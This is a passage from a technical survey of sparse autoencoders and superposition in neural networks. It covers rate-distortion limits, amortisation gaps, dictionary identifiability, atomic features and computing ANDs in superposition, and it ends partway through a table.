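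Requiring one concept per unit can never improve the best trade-off between rate and distortion, because it only removes options. To find the size of the loss, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts have orthogonal directions of unit length and are either on or off. They also assume that biases are zero and that each unit reads and writes a plain sum of concepts. For an SAE with one concept per unit, they then show that

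D + R = the average number of active concepts.

Each active concept adds 1 to the rate if the SAE has a unit for it and 1 to the squared error if it doesn't. If 20 concepts are active on average and the SAE has units for 15 of them, the rate is 15 and the squared error is 5.

The identity depends heavily on the directions being orthogonal, which rules out superposition. If directions overlap, writing one concept also affects the error along others, and the sum may not stay constant.

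A unit that stands for two concepts can beat this limit because it reduces the error by 2 and adds only 1 to the rate. Mencattini and colleagues work out when this pays for three concepts and two units. Suppose an SAE has one unit for concept j and another for concept k, and consider replacing the first with a unit that writes i + j whenever both are present. With both units allowed to be active, the replacement reduces the error if

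pᵢⱼ + pᵢⱼₖ > pⱼ + pⱼₖ,

where each p is the probability that exactly the named concepts are active. The left side is the probability that i and j occur together, and the right side is the probability that j occurs without i. The joint unit therefore wins when more than half of the inputs with j also contain i.

This explains why Mencattini and colleagues attribute merging to co-occurrence instead of correlation. If i is present on 60% of inputs, the condition holds even when i and j are independent. The distinction matters less for rare features, since two features each active on one input in 50,000 meet the condition only if they are strongly dependent. The example also assumes that the joint unit stays off when only one concept is present, which in practice requires a threshold or a bias.

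In their main synthetic test, Mencattini and colleagues used 20 concepts in six dimensions, so the concept directions overlapped. They trained TopK SAEs with one to eight active units and varied the penalty on polysemanticity. A tighter limit on any one of the three quantities worsened the trade-off between the other two, which suggests that the qualitative result holds even when the directions are not orthogonal.

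The true concepts in language models are unknown, so the researchers tested nine existing measures of SAE quality on SAEs trained on Gemma. They reasoned that a good measure of polysemanticity should fall as the limits on rate and error become looser. On TopK SAEs, the score from automated interpretation, in which a language model describes and scores the units, moved in the wrong direction in 89% of comparisons. Only two of the nine measures did better than chance, and neither by much.

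Two trained SAEs can violate the expected order even when the measure is accurate, which weakens this test. The theorem concerns the lowest polysemanticity possible within given limits, but ordinary training doesn't optimise for this.

### Description length and effective features

Counting active units ignores the size of the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed in 2024 to view SAE features as a compression code and to balance accuracy against description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the features. In the SAE example, identifying the active units takes about 11.4 bits per unit. A dictionary sixteen times larger would add 4 bits per unit, or 256 bits per input. Including description length in the objective therefore discourages splitting features into ever finer variants unless the error falls enough to justify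 the extra bits.

Using co-occurrence in the code also weakens the case for merging concepts. If concept j almost always comes with concept i, a code that treats units separately spends the full number of bits on each, so a joint unit saves about 11 bits. A code that uses the co-occurrence needs almost no bits for j once it has sent i, so keeping separate units adds little to the code length. Part of the bit count that Mencattini and colleagues calculate therefore comes from assigning the same number of bits to every active unit.

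*Superposition as Lossy Compression* applies entropy to a different question, how many features a layer effectively uses. Let pᵢ be unit i's share of the total activation, summed over all units and inputs. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If m units have equal shares, F equals m. The ratio F/d measures superposition, and a value above 1 means that features must share dimensions.

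The paper justifies this with Shannon's source coding theorem, interpreting F as the smallest number of neurons that can carry the features without interference. The theorem doesn't support this interpretation, because it gives the average number of bits needed to encode one item drawn from the distribution p, whereas a layer has to represent several features at once, each with its own value.

If a million features are used equally, F is a million whether one or a thousand are active at a time, although the number active, k, strongly affects the width a decoder needs. F can also be misleading when features are used unequally. If one of a layer's 1,000 features accounts for half of the total activation and the rest share the other half equally, F is about 63. With 100 dimensions, the layer's ratio of F to dimensions would be 0.63, which indicates no superposition, even though the layer stores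 ten times as many features as it has dimensions.

F can still be a useful index for comparing similar networks. In toy models with known features, F had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. F also fell when networks were trained with more dropout, which fits the idea that redundancy leaves less room for separate features. But F may also change if a network uses the same number of features more or less evenly.

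### Do the theories predict SAE scaling laws?

Researchers have fitted formulas to the way SAE error falls as the dictionary grows. The best-known is by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-4. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, give it as

L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls toward the floor B as the dictionary grows. At k = 50, Gao and colleagues found α = 0.181, so doubling the dictionary removes about 12% of the error above the floor.

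Rate-distortion theory gives a formula of the same kind for white activations. The number of possible supports grows as nᵏ, so the rate R grows as (k/d) log₂ n, and the distortion D = σ² · 2^(−2R) becomes proportional to n^(−2k/d). This matches the fitted laws, in which larger dictionaries help more when more units are active, and wider models need more units to reach the same error at fixed k, as the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports from Gao and colleagues' results.

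However, the formula gives the wrong size for the exponent. For the language model Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, it gives 0.028 at k = 50, but Zaher and colleagues measured roughly 0.15 at the same relative depth as the GPT-4 layer. In the formula, an exponent of 0.15 corresponds to about 670 dimensions. If the activations lay on a smooth 20-dimensional surface, the same counting argument would give an exponent of 5, far above anything observed. Predicting the exponent from the theory would require a good model of how activations are distributed.

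Zaher and colleagues tried to base such a model on the geometry of the activations. They analysed 844 released SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and estimated two main properties of each layer. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which activations vary locally, and curvature is how quickly the surface they lie on bends away from a flat approximation. Across the layers of the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in α, or 87% when predicting layers left out of the fit. Geometry also predicted held-out blocks of layers better than formulas based on depth.

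Intrinsic dimension and curvature are strongly correlated in real models, so the researchers trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces in 128 dimensions, where they could vary each property separately. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature mainly determined the error left at the largest dictionary. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, as expected, because these surfaces had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs could use 32 active units.

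This also helps explain why curvature predicted α so well in Gemma. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor, so the main fits assumed there was none. If there is a floor, it flattens the error curve, and these fits underestimate α. Three layers of each model had enough sizes to fit a floor, and among them, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. Six layers are too few to establish a general rule.

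Rate-distortion theory doesn't support a floor on reconstruction error that remains at unlimited dictionary size. With enough columns, any given activation h has a column pointing in almost exactly its direction, so even one active unit can bring the error close to zero. For white activations in 4,096 dimensions, reaching 20% error with one active unit would take about 2⁴⁷⁵⁵ columns. A fitted floor must therefore reflect either how slowly the error falls at practical sizes or a failure of training to find better dictionaries. Zaher and colleagues likewise don't treat the error of their largest SAEs as an infinite-width limit.

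*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted a related law to TopK SAEs with about 16,000 to 65,000 units. The fitted constants imply that reconstruction error has a floor of about 7% of the variance at k = 64, but a fourfold range of sizes is weak evidence about what would happen with millions of units.

### When low error hides lost information

Squared error weights each direction in proportion to its variance, but a later layer may depend on directions with little variance. He et al. saw signs of this in Qwen3. Increasing the number of active units hardly changed the variance explained, but it generally improved the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations. The extra units apparently carried information that affected the predictions more than the squared error.

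SAEs with the same reconstruction error can differ in how much they reduce a linear probe's accuracy, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose one input gives the vector (1.5, 0) and another gives (0, 1.5). One SAE shortens the first vector to length 1 and copies the second exactly, while another does the opposite. Both have the same squared error and one active unit per input, but a penalised linear probe for the first coordinate loses accuracy only with the first SAE. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that such pairs of SAEs exist for every strength of the probe's penalty.

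Deshpande then trained SAEs to protect these readouts. The method fits one set of linear probes to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, using the same targets, and adds the disagreement between their predictions to the usual squared error. In three runs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, using SAEs with 16,384 units and about 32 active, this reduced the disagreement on new data by 10.6% to 11.4%. The squared error was slightly lower than in matching SAEs trained the usual way. Two SAEs with almost the same error and sparsity can therefore preserve noticeably different information.

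The designer can also choose which readouts to protect. In a test on synthetic data, Deshpande specified a group of weak features in advance, and the method reduced disagreement for that group by 25% with no measurable increase in squared error. In rate-distortion terms, choosing the readouts changes the definition of distortion, so the limited bits go to the directions those readouts depend on.

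The improvement on GPT-2 was an average, and some readouts got worse. Deshpande also fitted new probes to the reconstructions, whereas the later layers of a trained network have fixed weights. On a test of whether GPT-2 could identify the indirect object of a sentence, the new SAEs did worse than the ordinary ones. On the language model Pythia, they were no better than ordinary SAEs when a probe could use only a few SAE units. Preserving information for a new linear probe is different from preserving the network's behaviour, and neither guarantees that individual units correspond to clear concepts.

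## Learned encoders and unknown dictionaries

Unlike a receiver in coding theory, an SAE has to learn its dictionary from samples of h, without seeing the true feature values. Its encoder has to estimate all the values in a single pass, while a receiver may run many rounds of computation on each message.

Amortisation means using one fixed encoder instead of running a separate optimisation for each input, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as dictionary learning with the added constraint that the feature values must come from the encoder. When an SAE fails to find the true features, the fault may therefore lie in the dictionary, the encoder or both.

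### Why one layer cannot be exact

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a basic SAE always has an amortisation gap when the layer has fewer dimensions than features and any set of up to k features can be active, with k at least 2. Under these conditions, no linear map followed by a ReLU returns the correct values on every input, even if the dictionary allows a per-input optimiser to do so.

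For nonnegative features, the proof needs only the matrix M = VᵀW, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is the response of probe i to feature j:

1. Activate feature j alone. Its own reading must equal its value, so Mⱼⱼ = 1. The ReLU must remove every other reading, so Mᵢⱼ is zero or negative.
2. Activate features i and j together. The reading of feature i is now xᵢ + Mᵢⱼxⱼ, and it must still equal xᵢ, so Mᵢⱼ = 0.
3. Repeat this for every pair. M is then the n-by-n identity matrix, which has rank n. But M has rank at most d, which is smaller than n.

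The earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees shows the conflict. The negative overlaps make the readout exact when one feature is active, but they make its values wrong when two are active.

The argument also covers TopK encoders and JumpReLU encoders, which set readings below a threshold to zero, because both leave the readings they keep unchanged. It doesn't cover encoders that output only "on" or "off", which can identify supports without error given a suitable dictionary, such as the polynomial dictionary from group testing. The theorem is therefore an obstacle to recovering exact values, but not necessarily exact supports. It also doesn't give a minimum size for the gap.

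Rangamani et al. and Nguyen et al. had already shown that one-layer autoencoders can recover sparse features. O'Neill et al. explain that these results concern random inputs, allow a small chance of failure, and assume that the weights start close to the true dictionary. Their own theorem covers every possible input, so it is compatible with the earlier results.

### Measured gaps and deeper encoders

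O'Neill and colleagues measured this gap on generated data with 16 features, 3 of them active, in 8 dimensions. They paired each learned unit with one true feature and averaged the correlations within the pairs, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery apart from order and scale. They first trained encoders directly on the true feature values. A network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a one-layer encoder, and the difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When each method also had to learn the dictionary, per-input sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE.

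On one layer of GPT-2 Small, an encoder with a hidden layer left 5.5% of the variance unexplained using 31 active units, while an ordinary SAE left 6.1% unexplained using 36. Its units also had a higher median score for automated interpretation, 0.83 against about 0.6. The interpretation scores deserve some caution, because Mencattini and colleagues found that a score of this kind was a poor measure of polysemanticity.

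*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took a trained SAE with a sparse dictionary and compared its encoder with a form of orthogonal matching pursuit, which computes the best coefficients for the columns it selects. The two methods agreed on about 82% of the columns, and recomputing the coefficients lowered the relative error by 0.024.

A deeper encoder can avoid the rank argument by refining its estimate from layer to layer. In *Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference*, Karan, Shah and colleagues (2024) built a network whose layers each perform one round of approximate message passing. The designer supplies the matrix, and training determines only the function that each layer applies to its readings. They proved that gradient descent can learn functions that perform as well as those a designer would choose if the distribution of signal values were known. In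 the limit of large dimensions, the network's error matches that of Bayes-optimal message passing, which researchers conjecture is the lowest error achievable in polynomial time.

The theorem assumes a random Gaussian matrix and independent signal entries with a smooth distribution. Strictly speaking, a smooth distribution rules out features that are exactly zero on most inputs. The training examples also include the true signals, so a deep encoder can learn how feature values are distributed, but the result does not show how to find an unknown dictionary.

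### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed experiments to find which part of an SAE fails. They drew random Gaussian dictionaries and gave each active feature a value between 0 and 1. When feature 1 was active, the other active features came from the first half of the feature list in the training data and from the second half in the test data. An encoder that relies on which features usually occur together should do badly on these new combinations, while a decoder that solves each input separately should not.

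Their per-input decoder was FISTA, a fast iterative method for solving the lasso. They ran it with the true dictionary as an oracle, to show how much a decoder could recover from h. A second version, DL-FISTA, learned the dictionary by alternating between estimating the feature values and updating the columns. They compared both with SAEs that used ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching pursuit encoders.

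With n = 50 to 200 features, k = 3 to 10 of them active, the oracle's correlation with the true features rose sharply to nearly 1 at a width of about 2k ln(n/k). This is the compressed-sensing formula with a constant of 2, and it gives 433 dimensions for a million features with 20 active. DL-FISTA's correlation rose in the same way at somewhat larger widths. The SAEs' correlations also rose with width but levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even where the oracle's was nearly 1.

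More data didn't remove this plateau. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 with up to 100,000 inputs, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

The researchers then kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA:

| Dictionary | Decoder | Correlation with true features |
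|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | about the same |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA, starting from the encoder's output | about the same |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95 |
| True dictionary | FISTA | at least 0.95 |

With 5,000 features, the best lasso penalty raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the oracle. The learned columns had the right lengths, but their average cosine similarity to the true columns was only 0.2 to 0.35. On inputs with 10 active features, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 units, of which about one was correct. The TopK SAE activated the right number of units, but only 3% of those units were correct.

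TopK was an exception with 100 features, where its encoder was weaker than its dictionary. The dictionary's columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on the new combinations. Only about half of the units the encoder activated were correct. According to the paper's text, the advantage of TopK dictionaries disappears with 5,000 features, but one figure caption gives a similarity above 0.9 at every size.

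### Too little data and coupled errors

DL-FISTA also failed with large dictionaries: with 10,000 features, its correlation with the true features fell to about 0.3, while the oracle's stayed above 0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main unsolved problem. However, these runs used only 5,000 training inputs with 10 active features each, so each feature appeared about five times. When DL-FISTA succeeded with 100 features and 1,000 inputs, each feature appeared about 100 times. A shortage of data may therefore explain the failure with large dictionaries, and this is less of a problem for SAEs trained on billions of tokens. The shortage cannot explain why the SAEs plateaued with 100 features.

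Replacing the encoder after training also can't rule out that the encoder harmed the dictionary during training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) argues that the dictionary determines which explanations of an input are available, and that the inferred feature values determine how training changes the dictionary. A poor encoder can thus produce a poor dictionary that no later decoder can repair. DL-FISTA used per-input decoding throughout training and learned better dictionaries at small sizes, which fits this account.

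A stronger encoder may still fail on combinations of features that were absent from training. In an example with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on the feature pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) and tested them on (1, 3). Adding a hidden layer of 256 units made recovery almost perfect on the training pairs, but the SAE assigned every input from the new pair to one of the training pairs.

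Linear probes also fail on new combinations. Suppose that the three directions in this example are 120 degrees apart, the first is twice as long as the others, and a classifier must decide whether x₁ is above 1/2. A linear classifier that is perfect on the training pairs computes x₁ − x₃/2 when features 1 and 3 are active. It misses every case where x₁ is between 1/2 and 1/2 + x₃/2, so its accuracy on these pairs drops to 75%.

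### Results on Pythia and Gemma

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well a classifier could use each method's output to sort texts into categories. They used eight datasets and trained each method three times.

| Mean test accuracy | DL-FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 units | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
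| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 units | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. The Pythia result is less informative because DL-FISTA's lead of 0.17 points is about the size of the uncertainty in the raw-activation score, and the methods were trained on only 50,000 tokens.

These results show that per-input decoding is practical with 16,384 units, but they don't test new combinations of features, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. The scores for raw activations also show that high classification accuracy doesn't require finding the true features.

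### When data determine the dictionary

Reordering the dictionary's columns along with their feature values, or doubling a column while halving its feature's values, leaves every activation vector unchanged. Therefore, no method can recover more than the dictionary up to the order and scale of its columns. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, derived conditions under which the data determine the dictionary up to these changes.

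If only one feature is active at a time, each activation vector points along one column, so n inputs, one for each feature, are enough to find all n directions. With k active features, the activation vectors that share a support span a k-dimensional subspace. If every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, the subspaces for two supports with exactly one feature in common intersect in a line along that feature's direction.

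Recovering an unknown dictionary requires supports that are diverse as well as sparse. If two features always occur together, every subspace that contains one direction also contains the other, so the data determine the plane the two directions span but not the directions themselves.

Hillar and Sommer proved that k + 1 random inputs from every possible support (set of k active features) are enough to identify the dictionary. For a million features with 20 active, that is about 10¹⁰³ inputs. The theorem's bound is far larger than the amount of data needed in practice. For 100 features with 10 active, it is about 2 × 10¹⁴ inputs, but DL-FISTA needed only about 1,000.

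Guarantees that need far fewer inputs exist for dictionaries with no more columns than dimensions. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, proved that on the order of n³/(n − k)² well-spread inputs suffice for n features with k active per input. If the constant is one, that is about 1,000 inputs for 1,000 features with 20 active. But such a dictionary has no superposition. For dictionaries with more columns than dimensions, *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) credits Arora and colleagues, among others, with the first algorithms that need only polynomial time and data. These algorithms relied on strong assumptions about the data, and at the time nobody knew whether those assumptions were necessary.

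Even a known dictionary may not determine which features are active. Rotating two unit vectors around their sum gives another pair with the same sum, so if all four vectors are columns, an h equal to that sum could come from either pair. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved more generally that, for some dictionaries, every continuous SAE encoder that uses all the columns has an equally accurate alternative that activates different units on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same dictionary but identify different features in the same text.

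The restricted isometry property would rule this out, but checking it for every possible support is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues propose checking it only for pairs of supports that occur, and prove that the feature values are nearly unique if it holds for those pairs. This weaker condition still excludes dictionaries with two almost parallel columns, since any two features in use will appear in some pair of inputs. Their modified SAEs, which also allow negative values, were more stable between training runs and had lower reconstruction error. Stability is necessary for finding the true features but does not prove that a method has found them, because every run could make the same mistake.

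### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Under Hillar and Sommer's conditions, any method that reconstructs all the data exactly with k active units must have found the true dictionary. SAEs don't meet these conditions. They leave some error, nobody knows the true k, and the data may not contain enough different supports.

A moderate reconstruction error is compatible with very different dictionaries. Suppose an SAE leaves 10% of the variance unexplained in data with a million equally common features. It could have learned 900,000 directions exactly and missed the other 100,000 completely. It could also have every direction wrong by about 18 degrees, since a column with cosine similarity c to the true direction loses a fraction 1 − c² of that feature's squared length.

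Zero reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features when there are too few training inputs. In the synthetic experiments with 5,000 training inputs, an SAE with 5,000 units could have stored each input as a dictionary column and reconstructed it perfectly with one active unit. Measuring error on new inputs would reveal this memorization, but not whether the SAE had confused two features that always occur together.

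Other common scores have a similar weakness. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A convincing description of a unit is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that unit's direction.

### The theory of atomic features

If SAEs of different sizes learn different dictionaries, it is unclear whether a single true dictionary exists. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that one does if features are sparse and combine freely. They call the features in this dictionary atomic.

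Their first theorem compares the true dictionary, which has n columns and at most k active features, with any other dictionary that reconstructs every activation vector exactly. It assumes that both dictionaries satisfy a weak form of restricted isometry. No alternative can reconstruct every vector with fewer than k active units, and one with exactly n columns and k active units must be the true dictionary. An alternative with fewer than n columns must use at least 2k active units on some inputs. For a million features with 20 active, removing one column therefore raises the maximum number of active units from 20 to at least 40.

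The simplest case has three feature directions in a plane, with the third halfway between the first two. Only one feature is active at a time. If we drop the third column from the dictionary, we need both remaining columns to represent the third feature.

To prove the general case, suppose that a rival never needs more than 2k − 1 active units. Each true direction is a combination of some of the rival's columns. Any k true features can be active together, and a single set of at most 2k − 1 rival columns must describe all their combinations, so the k features use at most 2k − 1 rival columns between them. Any 2k true directions are linearly independent, so they use at least 2k rival columns. Peng and colleagues show that, given these two bounds, each true feature can be assigned its own rival column, so the rival has at least n columns.

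For almost every choice of directions, a second bound is much stronger when many columns are missing. For example, in 4,096 dimensions, an exact dictionary with 10% fewer columns would need at least 411 active units on some inputs.

The first theorem assumes that every set of k features can occur together with varied values, but real features often exclude one another, as token-identity features do. The theorem also does not cover larger dictionaries with k or more active units, or SAEs with some reconstruction error.

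A second theorem, which the researchers call the recovery principle, is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. It requires that, for every pair of features, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size. A dictionary with m columns then recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features after the m most common. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows as √m, so doubling it takes four times as many columns. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. The poor dictionaries in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments suggest that SAE training doesn't always get close enough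 to the lowest possible error for the theorem to apply.

### Testing for stable features

The recovery principle predicts that larger SAEs keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-unit SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. Some 26% to 59% of directions matched between SAEs trained on different datasets. Principal components, the directions of greatest variance, matched in at most 15% of cases.

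A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, though the researchers also report results for other thresholds. Random directions in thousands of dimensions usually have far smaller similarities, so the SAEs clearly share structure. But an equal mixture of two orthogonal features has a similarity of 0.707 to each of them, so a mixed direction can count as a match for a pure one.

The theory also predicts that a broad feature can seem to disappear as SAEs grow and then return. Suppose a model has features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one column, an SAE learns a general pet direction. With two, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no unit responds to all pets. With three, it can represent all three features separately. Peng and colleagues observed this sequence for a feature that marks words beginning with "a". Its recovery fell and then rose as the SAEs grew.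 The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active units as the largest ones.

This conflicts with earlier evidence on absorption, in which a unit for a general concept doesn't respond because a more specific unit responds instead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes absorption as a failure that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't fix. The new tests used text-embedding models, so repeating them on the internal layers of a language model would help settle the disagreement.

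### Features with more than one dimension

All of these results assume that each feature has a single column, but some features may need more. Days of the week or colours, for example, may lie on a circle, with neighbouring values close together. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary features can still produce such curves if their values are correlated, and they found small sets of SAE features that trace the curves for dates and colours. Nelson and colleagues instead treat an SAE as approximating a curved surface with flat patches. Each patch may be identifiable without corresponding to a separate concept.

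In the coding picture, a feature with b dimensions would have a block of b columns, and its value would be a vector of b numbers. The activation vector becomes

h = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + Wₙxₙ,

where each Wᵢ is now a d-by-b matrix. The support is the set of active blocks, so identifying 20 active features out of a million still takes 338 bits. An ordinary SAE that treats two-dimensional features as separate pairs has to identify 40 active columns out of two million, which takes about 678 bits. A decoder for blocks would measure the length of each block's reading and keep or discard the whole block.

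Multidimensional features require only moderately more width. Applying the counting argument for restricted isometry to blocks gives a width of order kb + k log(n/k). Without noise, 81 random measurements are enough to determine any 20 active two-dimensional features, compared with 41 for 20 one-dimensional features.

Because the columns of a block are always active together, the data can identify the subspace they span but not the individual columns. An SAE trained on points spread evenly around a circle would still have to choose particular directions. With one unit allowed per input, eight evenly spaced columns leave an error of about 5%, and sixteen leave about a quarter of that. With two allowed, three columns at 120 degrees reconstruct every point exactly, as does any rotation of them.

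Repeated training could therefore help distinguish the two accounts. If the circle consists of separate features that happen to form that shape, every run should find the same directions. If it is one two-dimensional feature with evenly spread values, the runs should find the same plane but different directions within it.

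## Computing with features in superposition

An SAE only has to read the features in one layer, but a network also has to combine them into new ones. For example, a later layer may need a feature for French recipes, which is active only when "French" and "recipe" are both active. That layer must compute the new feature from readings that contain interference, and keep the error small enough for the next layer to compute further features from the result.

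Even when a linear probe can read two features, adding their readings and applying a higher cut-off may not compute their AND. In the 3,721-neuron polynomial dictionary, for example, active features read at least 1 and inactive ones at most 60/61. With both features active, the sum can be as low as 2, but on some inputs with only one active it exceeds 2.2, so no cut-off separates the two cases. Applying a cut-off to every feature before adding would solve the problem, but it would take a million neurons, one per feature.

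### All pairwise ANDs from random sets of neurons

If x₁ and x₂ are on/off values, a neuron that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes their AND. With one neuron per pair, a million features would need about 5 × 10¹¹ neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to compute every pairwise AND with far fewer:

1. Each neuron adds up a random set of features, which includes each feature with probability p, and has a bias of −1. It therefore turns on only when at least two features in its set are active.
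2. To read the AND of a particular pair, average the outputs of all neurons whose sets contain both features.

When both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. When only one is active, each outputs the number of other active features in its set, which is (k − 1)p on average. A small p keeps this error low, but each pair has only about p²d neurons in common, so p cannot be much smaller than 1/√d. For a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as a power of log n.

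For a million features with 20 active, a union bound shows that about 170,000 neurons are enough to compute all 5 × 10¹¹ pairwise ANDs correctly on 99% of inputs, if we apply a cut-off just below 1 to each average. Each neuron then reads about 24,000 features, and any two features share about 100 neurons.

This calculation assumes each input feature has its own input dimension. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, each neuron also picks up interference from every feature in its set, totaling about √(pnk/d). With p near 1/√d and k fixed, this interference is small only when d is well above n^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives the same power of n, although its single-layer theorem gives √n.

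Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random Gaussian weights makes all pairwise ANDs linearly readable, so training may not be necessary. The probe for a pair gives a neuron a weight of +1 if the neuron's weights for the two features have the same sign, and −1 otherwise. When both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the +1 neurons respond more strongly as a group than the −1 neurons. When only one feature is active, the two groups' contributions cancel on average.

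### Keeping errors from building up

Small errors can grow as they pass through a deep network. If every layer doubled the error, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers, enough to turn an "off" into an "on". Hänni and colleagues therefore insert an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs, which takes in a superposed code and returns the same features with less interference. The ReLU removes values below its cut-off, and averaging over many neurons reduces the remaining interference. This works for up to about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

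A network that alternates the two kinds of layer can carry out a circuit of n features and L steps with 2L layers of width about n^(2/3)k². It succeeds on nearly all inputs that keep few features active at every step. For a million features with 20 active, this formula gives 10,000 × 400, or four million neurons per layer, before constants and logarithms are included. Using one neuron per feature would take only one million. The theorem shows that deep computation in superposition is possible for large enough n, but it doesn't provide a practical design at this size.

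Hänni and colleagues cite some weak evidence that real networks correct errors. Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to an activation vector in GPT-2 Small hardly affect the output. This insensitivity could have causes other than error correction.

### A lower bound from counting parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how far any design could compress such computation. Suppose a fixed architecture must be able to compute any list of N ANDs by changing only its parameters. Different lists need different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to specify the list.

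Specifying a list of a million ANDs among a million features takes about 39 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, this requires 4.9 million parameters, or one square weight matrix of width 2,200. Even a layer that only rearranges a million features in an arbitrary order needs about 18.5 million bits. In general, the bound is of order N log N bits, so a network with a fixed number of square layers and a fixed precision needs a width of order √(N log N).

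The bound has the same form if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Adler and Shavit prove this by treating each list of ANDs as a codeword whose symbols are the correct outputs on all possible inputs. If the codewords differ in enough places, the network's outputs identify the list despite the errors, as in an error-correcting code.

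Storing features requires far less width than computing them. With a fixed number of active features, a width of order log N is enough to represent N features. Doubling the width therefore squares the number of features a layer can store, but only about quadruples the number it can compute.

The earlier construction, in which 170,000 neurons make 5 × 10¹¹ ANDs readable, doesn't violate the bound. Computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed task, so the layer's parameters don't have to specify which ANDs will be used. The probes specify that, and a network that used them would have to store them in its next layer.

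Adler and Shavit also give a construction with about √N log N neurons, close to the lower bound:

1. Estimate every input feature from the superposed code.
2. Assign each output AND a random set of neurons as its codeword, and send both of its inputs to all of those neurons.
3. Apply a bias of −1 and a ReLU, so that a codeword's neurons turn on together only when both inputs are active.
4. Average over each codeword, write the results into a new superposed code, and remove the remaining noise with a threshold.

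The first step is linear, so the designer can multiply its matrix by the next one in advance. The running network then uses only d-by-d matrices and doesn't need one neuron per feature. Inputs that appear in very many ANDs need separate treatment, because their codewords would cover too many neurons. The basic construction also assumes that at most two features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log n, and for k = 20, k·2ᵏ alone is about 21 million. The lower bound doesn't depend on the two-feature assumption and applies to any activation function.

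### Four thresholds for the same task

Both papers leave out constant factors. Li and colleagues calculated them for a simpler setting, in which a random Gaussian dictionary stores the features and a separate threshold unit for each pair of features reads the activation vector h, which has width d. Each unit adds the readings of its two features, so without interference its score is 0, 1 or 2.

The required width depends on whether the cut-off is set at the midpoint, 3/2, or optimised. It also depends on whether the *expected number* of wrong outputs must go to zero, or only the *probability* of any wrong output.

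| What must go to zero | Cut-off | Width when log k is much smaller than log n | Width for n = 1,000,000, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
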